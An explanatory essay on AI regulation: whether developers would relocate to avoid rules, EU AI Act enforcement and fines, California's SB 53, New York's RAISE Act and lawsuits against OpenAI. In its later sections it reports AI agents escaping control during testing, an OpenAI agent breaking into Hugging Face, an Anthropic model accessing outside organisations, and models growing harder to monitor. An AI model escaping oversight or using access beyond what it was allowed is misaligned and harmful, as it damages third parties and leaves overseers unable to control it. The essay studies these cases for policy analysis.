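The best-known threat to leave the EU came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. He said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but that "if we can't comply we will cease operating". Two days later he wrote that the company was excited to continue operating in Europe and had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year and later expanded to other European cities.

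His first statement was conditional, so it was milder than the headlines suggested. It was also useful in negotiation, because OpenAI had been lobbying the EU not to treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk. The final act did not treat them all that way, but how much the threat contributed is unclear because other companies and some governments wanted the same thing.

In 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that California's SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that it applied to any company doing business in California, so moving headquarters would not exempt a company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly objecting to how it selected the models it covered. He signed a narrower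 law a year later, and the leading developers stayed in California.

In 2025 there were again reports that OpenAI might leave California, this time because the state's attorney general was examining its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The attorney general allowed the restructuring that October and said that OpenAI had committed to staying in California. When a company threatens to leave, a state can therefore ask it to commit to staying in return for approval.

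Companies do move between American states. In 2024, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, citing a California law about what schools tell parents. Such a move costs far less than leaving the country, and the company can still hire and sell in California. A state is therefore in a weaker position than the federal government if its rules depend on where a company is headquartered.

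At least one developer has since asked California to go further. In October 2026, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*). A company that expected to relocate to avoid strict rules would have little reason to propose them, though companies may find it easier to support a strict rule that also applies to their competitors.

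### Products held back from Europe

Market withdrawal has been much more common than relocation, and has usually been temporary.

| Product | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Blocked users in Italy in March 2023 after an order from the privacy authority | Returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a way to object to training |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | Left the EU out of its early launches in 2023 | Opened in the EU in July 2023, after talks with the Irish authority |
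| Apple Intelligence | Announced in June 2024 that the EU would have to wait, citing competition law | Arrived on European iPhones in April 2025 |
| Llama models that process images (Meta) | Announced in July 2024 that it would withhold them, citing unpredictable regulation | Kept EU-based developers out of the licence, but launched a text-only assistant in Europe in March 2025 |
| Sora (OpenAI's video generator) | Left the EU out of the launch in December 2024 | Opened in the EU in February 2025 |

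The companies mostly blamed privacy and competition law, so these delays are weak evidence of how they would respond to safety rules. Some delay might have happened anyway, since companies often launch a new product in a few countries first. ChatGPT's return to Italy is the clearest case of regulation working, because the authority listed its demands and OpenAI changed the product to meet most of them.

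Meta held out longest. Its licence for Llama 3.2 barred people and companies based in the EU from using the image-processing models directly, but let Europeans use products that other companies had built with them. Meta could therefore avoid dealing with European developers without giving up all use of its models in Europe, and it did not relocate any operations.

The regulating jurisdiction has to weigh the harm from these withdrawals against the protection its rules provide. But a delayed product launch does much less harm than losing a company, and the delay often gave the regulator time to obtain changes.

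### Could a developer leave the United States?

A government might be able to stop a developer from leaving its home country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues this about American companies. To escape American control completely, a developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it still rented computers from an American cloud provider, the government could act through the provider.

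The president could first use export controls to keep the chips in the country. Shipping a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if the company is only moving its own property. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. It could not keep this secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would let the president go further. If the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the government can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign person or country has an interest. A developer moving to another country would almost certainly need such transactions. Neither power requires a vote in Congress, and people who break the restrictions can go to prison.

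Redwood also considers a developer that abandons its American assets and starts again abroad. It would have to rebuild its models without the weights it left behind. The US government could press chip manufacturers not to sell to it by threatening their access to American equipment. International banks that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would avoid it too. The government has used banks in a similar way against offshore gambling firms. Redwood thinks only a company already extremely far ahead of its rivals could survive this.

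In the relocation condition, the export controls make M extremely high and losing banks and suppliers makes L extremely high, so the developer would stay even if complying with American rules were very expensive.

The legal case is strong for chips but less certain for model weights. The emergency powers act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 American courts blocked an attempt to ban TikTok partly because of that exemption. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers weights, since they are files of numbers. But the government has other powers over weights, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026.

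### What governments have done so far

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the American use of export controls.

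This supports Redwood's view that the government has the tools and is willing to use them. It acted without a new law and at a time when nobody was trying to leave.

The order also gave Anthropic a good reason to leave the US. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Proell, wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU explore hosting the company, and offered "legal certainty, market access, capital". He did not explain how this could work and expected scepticism, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). The EU has the best-known AI law in the world, but a company may prefer strict rules that it can predict to a lenient government that can suddenly cut off its customers.

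Anthropic did not move. The government had begun to relax its restrictions by 1 July, so the test lasted less than three weeks (Knudsen 2026, *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*). In a separate dispute, Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. It lost 2–1 on appeal, then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

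A closer example is Manus, which makes AI agents but does not train frontier models. It moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese authorities then examined whether the deal complied with export controls. A small AI company can change countries quickly, but its former home country may still try to assert control, and a frontier developer would attract attention much sooner.

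### Growth abroad

Redwood's argument is weaker if a developer expands abroad gradually. Redwood predicts a backlash if a developer slowly moved its staff and data centres abroad, but each new foreign office or data centre can look like ordinary growth. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centres overseas, and Oracle has built some (Inquisitr, *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad*, 2026). In October 2026 Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed an AI safety agreement with the country's government, but gave no headcount (Constantin, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, 2026).

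Companies build abroad to be near customers, electricity and engineers, so none of this is evidence that they are fleeing regulation. But a developer with enough foreign capacity could later move its training runs abroad without shipping any chips. Redwood did not find good estimates of where each frontier developer's computing power is, so outsiders cannot easily tell how close any of them is to having that much capacity.

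On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and said he would not let a proposed one in Finland go ahead. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that he gave no details of how he would enforce it.

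Trump's threat of a tax is better evidence of political will than of a policy. Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them* that Trump believes the most advanced AI must stay in American hands. A tax may also be harder to impose than a ban. Redwood says the restrictions it describes differ from Trump's tariffs, which a court had ruled against, because the tariffs were taxes. By the same reasoning, the president's emergency powers might let him block a data centre deal but not tax it.

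Political will could also weaken. A developer would presumably move to an ally such as Britain or Canada, and a future president might see little harm in that. Redwood replies, correctly, that the United States has often pressured allies over sanctions and chip exports. But using emergency powers against a popular American company with many shareholders would be more controversial at home than restricting sales to China.

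### Whether leading developers need to leave

A government that can stop developers from leaving may still regulate them lightly. The United States could keep every frontier developer and still ask only for voluntary commitments, as it did in 2023 and September 2026. In that case C is low, and developers have nothing to gain by moving. This is probably the simplest reason none has left.

Federal action has been less predictable than the voluntary pledges suggest. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation complained in June 2026 that his ad hoc measures were worse than anything Biden had proposed. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were publicly raising concerns about the safety of frontier models. Companies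 that want predictable rules may prefer a written law, even one with penalties.

The warning that developers would leave is a weak argument against a strict federal law, because the president could probably stop them. It is a stronger argument against strict laws in a small country or an American state, which cannot restrict chip exports or freeze bank transactions. These governments have to rely more on rules that apply to any developer with users in their territory.

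A better objection to strict national rules is that AI development can shift abroad without any company relocating. Redwood's argument covers only developers that are already American, not DeepSeek and Alibaba in China or Mistral in France. If American rules slowed American developers enough, customers and investors could turn to these rivals, and engineers could found new companies elsewhere. Export controls can make this harder by limiting access to chips, but some chips still get through. Rainey mentions that advanced Nvidia processors ended up in China despite a law against selling them there.

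### Small operators with open models

The companies most likely to go offshore are much smaller. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, compares AI with offshore finance. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to produce election misinformation with an unrestricted language model. Its holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey, so each country's regulator sees only part of the business.

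He also cites merchant ships, many of which fly the flags of Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules. He argues that software owners should find this easier than shipowners do, because ships are large and easy to track. The comparison works for small AI operators but not for frontier developers. A shipowner can change a ship's flag and still use the same ports, but a frontier developer that left the United States could lose access to its chips and banks.

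Nussbaum recognised in 2023 that the best systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, and expected models to become smaller and spread. Developers have since released many capable models openly. Anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards with some further training and run the model on rented computers. An operator who does this has no research staff to move and no reputation to protect, so both M and L are tiny. Such operators have usually made no safety promise, so penalties for broken promises would not affect them.

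In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The operators included companies registered in Britain and Estonia. According to the complaint, operators had adapted openly released image generators. By mid-2025 about ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving Californians. Local enforcement evidently worked against some of the sites, but new ones are cheap to set up.

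Nussbaum expects governments to make large technology companies help enforce the rules, as they made banks help enforce money laundering laws, and to depend on whistleblowers and journalists for much of the detection. He admits this may not work very well. It should work best against operators that need customers, since a website has to take payments and rent servers, while someone who runs a small model on their own computer to write propaganda doesn't have to do either.

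## The European code of practice and the fines behind it

The European Union can set conditions for selling a model to its 450 million people, though it cannot stop a developer from leaving the United States. The AI Act sets out what providers of general-purpose models must achieve, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to achieve it. A developer that refuses the code must still comply with the act.

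### What the law requires

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The provider of such a model has four duties:

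1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers that release their models openly are mostly exempt from the first two.

Providers of models that may pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these dangers.

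### What the code adds

These duties are so broad that a developer required to "assess and mitigate" a risk would not know how often to test or whom to tell. Independent experts drafted the three-chapter code to settle such details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

| Chapter | Who it is for | What signatories promise |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers | Record the required information on a standard form and keep it up to date |
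| Copyright | All providers | Obey robots.txt when collecting training data, leave paywalls alone, try to prevent infringing outputs and answer complaints |
| Safety and Security | Providers of systemic-risk models | Write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model before release, normally use outside evaluators, and report incidents by fixed deadlines |

The incident deadlines are the easiest promises to check. For example, a signatory has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

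The safety chapter resembles the frameworks developers had already written for themselves and shares one of their weaknesses, since each company still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. But a signatory has to give the Commission its framework and explain every revision, so when Anthropic changes a threshold, officials with legal powers can now ask for its reasons.

### What a signatory gains

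Signing the code mainly makes it easier for a company to demonstrate that it complies with the act, but signing is not proof of compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, according to *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign has to design its own measures and persuade officials that they are adequate. Under the Commission's guidelines, it should also expect more requests for information.

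Signing the code can also reduce a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the penalty rule, requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets the amount.

The code has no penalties of its own, so the Commission cannot fine a signatory just because it stops using outside evaluators. But the company loses part of its evidence that it assessed the risks properly, and if it has no other evidence, the Commission can fine it for breaching the act. No comparable law backed the White House pledges, so a company that broke one was in the same legal position as a company that had never signed.

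### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21, but it still included the large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The others include Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and ServiceNow. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list.

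xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into its sister company X over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

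Meta refused the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the act. The second complaint has some basis, since the act does not mention robots.txt or five-day deadlines. But a code that only repeated the act would not have helped companies understand what the act meant.

Meta has faced no visible consequences so far for refusing to sign the code, and the Commission has announced no action against it under the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed all three chapters, have received the most public scrutiny because their agents broke into other organisations' systems, so signing evidently does not protect a company from scrutiny after such an incident.

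### From a request to a fine

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has a range of powers of increasing severity. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists requests for information, then access to models, then corrective measures. Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) adds that the office can restrict models' access to the market.

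| Power | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | Yes, from 24 August |
| Evaluation | Obtain access to a model and test it, with outside experts if necessary | None |
| Required measures | Tell the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk | None |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU | None |
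| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can fine a provider without first using all its other powers. It can do so for intentionally or negligently breaching the act, but also for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure, so a company that obstructs the early stages risks a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply.

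Before requiring measures, the Commission can also negotiate with a provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. For example, a developer that promised to keep a dangerous model off the internet during tests would then face a fine for breaking that promise. This is the most direct way the act turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one, though the company has to make an offer first.

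### What became enforceable on 2 August 2026

The duties on new models have applied since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for neglecting the duties. Compliance during that year without fines was poor, at least on training data. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none.

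The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests three weeks later. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

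Mätzler, who represents model providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office titled the requests "Simple request for information". Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. If a company does not answer, the office can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

Amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, and rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will not apply until August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the fines for general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text marks each amended passage, and there are no marks in Article 101, which sets those fines.

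### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The act's first serious test concerns an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In Washington, the matter would probably have ended with the unsatisfactory voluntary answers.

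According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked for more information in November: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could begin that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

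The companies may have a good defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape during testing. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean deliberate trials, and OpenAI didn't mean to test an agent on Hugging Face.

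The Commission can answer that a provider must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which begins with the main training run under the Commission's guidelines. But those guidelines do not bind the courts. OpenAI could also point out that its agent attacked Hugging Face before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines began. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that, after that date, a company still had inadequate security for a model it was selling to Europeans.

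If the lawyers are right, the act has a large gap. Developers increasingly run their most capable models internally for months before release, and an escaped agent can do damage in Europe even if it isn't sold there.

### How large a fine could be

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its November 2026 securities filing. Four such quarters would make $68 billion a year, and 3% of that is $2.04 billion. But the law uses revenue from the previous financial year, which would be much lower for a company growing this fast.

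| Basis | Annual revenue | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, times four | $5.6 billion | $168 million |
| 2026, if the fourth quarter only equals the third | About $50 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | $2.04 billion |

The first line is a rough stand-in for 2025. The second uses the growth rates in the filing, which imply revenue of about $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion in the first two quarters of 2026. If the Commission fined Anthropic in December 2026, the maximum fine would be about $170 million. In January 2027, it would be about nine times higher. A short delay would therefore greatly increase the amount the Commission could impose, although delay usually makes a fine cheaper for the company.

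Suppose that skipping a safety test lets Anthropic release a model six weeks early and raises its sales by 5% during those weeks. (Both figures are invented.) With annual sales of $68 billion, the company would gain about $390 million. A fine of $2.04 billion would deter it if the chance of receiving the fine were above 19%, but a fine of $168 million would be too small to deter it even if the fine were certain.

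The law firm Freshfields interprets the ceiling on fines as based on the revenue of the whole corporate group. Google's maximum fine would therefore depend on its advertising revenue as well as its model sales, and Google could not lower it by putting its AI business in a small subsidiary.

Restricting sales could cost a developer more than any fine. If the EU accounted for a fifth of a company's revenue, eight weeks off the European market would cost it about 3% of its annual sales, as much as the maximum fine. The company would save some computing costs, but it might permanently lose customers to a rival. The act lets the Commission restrict sales where necessary and appropriate, but the Commission will probably do so rarely because European customers would lose a product they rely on.

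### Moving the seat and leaving the market

The act applies to sales in the EU, so moving a developer's headquarters doesn't change its obligations. If Anthropic moved from San Francisco to Singapore, it would still have to provide the same documents and safety assessments, and it could still be fined the same share of its worldwide revenue. Training abroad wouldn't avoid the copyright duty either if recital 106, which extends that duty to foreign training, turns out to have legal effect.

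A developer can still leave the EU market. A company with $68 billion in annual sales, a fifth of them in the EU, would give up $13.6 billion in sales a year to avoid a maximum fine of $2.04 billion. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales, but the fine would also be far from certain. Leaving makes sense only if complying is extremely expensive or the European business makes little profit.

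Holding back one model is much cheaper, and companies have done this several times, usually for a few months. It could become more common if the Commission starts to restrict models or demand costly changes. The act would then keep a risky model off the European market, which may be what the Commission wanted, but it would have little influence over how the developer used the model elsewhere.

The Commission also has less control over a company that releases its weights openly and has no European office. It can tell the company to withdraw the model, but it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded, and it may struggle to collect a fine.

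### Too few inspectors?

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough staff. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

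Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This is a reasonable answer because perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models, whereas the Irish privacy authority has taken the lead on nearly 2,000 complaints. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

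Checking what companies say is harder. According to an open letter sent to EU leaders in November and summarised by Uuk, the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The letter included a request that the EU build the capacity to verify them. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, as Gao (2026) reports in Yicai's *EU AI supervision enters the "substantive enforcement" stage*. More staff would help with both problems, but only if some of them can examine a frontier model competently. Developers pay people with that skill far more than the EU does.

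The Commission should at least be able to collect its fines faster than Ireland collects privacy fines. Unlike Ireland's, the Commission's fines can be enforced without a court's confirmation, and an appeal does not automatically suspend them. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase them.

### Pressure from Washington

Most of the companies that could face large fines are American. When the European Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the EU's competition rules for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". If the Commission fears tariffs on European cars, it may hesitate to fine OpenAI, however high the maximum fine is.

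Trump had been making such threats for some time before the Google fine, which suggests that they do not always work. His position has also weakened. According to Uuk's summary of Financial Times reporting, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, and the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement. But none of this shows that the Commission would fine an American AI company $1.5 billion. Its caution since August could be due to trade pressure or to the few months that any regulator needs to read the replies.

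### The burden on European companies

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the act for two years because they feared that unclear and overlapping rules would hold them back. Mistral signed the code that same summer. The Omnibus has since given the companies much of that delay for high-risk systems. The rules for those systems matter more to most European firms than the rules for frontier models do.

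The heaviest duties for models apply only to those with systemic risk, so a start-up training a small model can avoid them. The November open letter argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies. That is plausible for companies that buy AI from American developers, since they need to know whether it is safe. But a European developer trying to catch up would face the same costs as its rivals, with less revenue to cover them.

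The maximum fine is larger relative to revenue for small developers. It is €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to any company with revenue below €500 million. A start-up with revenue of €5 million could in theory owe three years' revenue, while a company above €500 million could owe at most eleven days' worth. Elsewhere the act limits small companies to the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such exception. Small developers have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate, and on the Court to enforce it.

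## American laws that penalise broken promises

California and New York require the largest AI developers to make safety promises and penalise those that break them. Unlike the EU, the two states mostly let developers decide what to promise. Older consumer laws also let governments sue a company that misled the public about its safety practices.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

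*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. It can also rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

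SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate whether they are following their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident before passing the bill, so losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so that break-in would count only if it met another part of the definition, for instance if a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring in a way that showed an increased catastrophic risk. The public can't read the reports because SB 53 exempts them from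 California's public records law, as CalMatters notes.

The law relies mainly on whistleblowers to detect violations. A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, and employees can sue if it does, according to the law firm Steptoe. But legislators removed contractors from this protection, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Contractors were well placed to notice the switched-off bioweapons filters that Anthropic's February risk report had missed.

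A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists four kinds of violation: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### New York's RAISE Act

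New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected at the time that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's law in many respects.

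| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
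| Who can add detailed rules | Mainly the legislature | The Department of Financial Services |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's original maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The most important remaining difference from California's law may be that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules. It could specify, without a new law, things that California leaves to the developer.

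### What a $1 million cap deters

At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier example, releasing a model six weeks early gained the company about $390 million. Even if Anthropic were certain to be caught, California would have to impose the maximum $1 million penalty for 390 violations to cancel that gain.

The cap is low even for the smallest company with these duties, which would have annual revenue of about $500 million. The same six-week head start and 5% rise in sales would bring that company about $2.9 million. If the penalty were certain, New York's $3 million for a repeat violation would be just enough to deter it, but California's would be too small.

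SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation. The total penalty could grow if a court counted each skipped test, or each day of a breach, as a separate violation, but no court has had to decide this yet.

Legislators had considered larger penalties. SB 53's maximum was $10 million until they cut it. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a training run that cost $1 billion (an invented figure), the caps would be $100 million and $300 million. The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide revenue would be higher still for the largest developers.

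However, a developer that breaks SB 53 may suffer more from the reaction of customers and legislators than from the fine. A court ruling that it had ignored its own safety framework would be much harder to dismiss than a critic's complaint, though nobody knows how much such a ruling would add to these informal penalties.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

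OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. No penalty over the release is publicly known, so this remains an allegation.

The dispute shows how much enforcement depends on drafting. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule. If the attorney general accepts a company's own reading whenever the text is unclear, companies have good reason to write unclearly.

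### The lawsuits against OpenAI and its rivals

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Later incidents gave him more to cite and led other plaintiffs to sue.

| Date in 2026 | Who sued whom | Main allegation | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida sued OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe | Damages and up to $10,000 per violation |
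| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law | An order against unauthorised access to computers |
| 12 November | Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit | Building ever more advanced AI is an unlawful business practice | A halt to new models |
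| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered it | Changed practices, OpenAI's profits from them, and $2,500 per violation |

These are all allegations, and news reports up to mid-November mention no ruling on any of them. By then, at least eight states were also suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

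California's case comes closest to penalising a broken promise. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during tests, missed signs that agents had escaped and broke its internal policies. OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has since published reports and strengthened its safeguards.

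The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law, not SB 53. The state may have chosen these laws partly for their remedies. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants a judge to prohibit OpenAI's practices and make the company return money people lost. A court order could delay a model for months, which would cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty.

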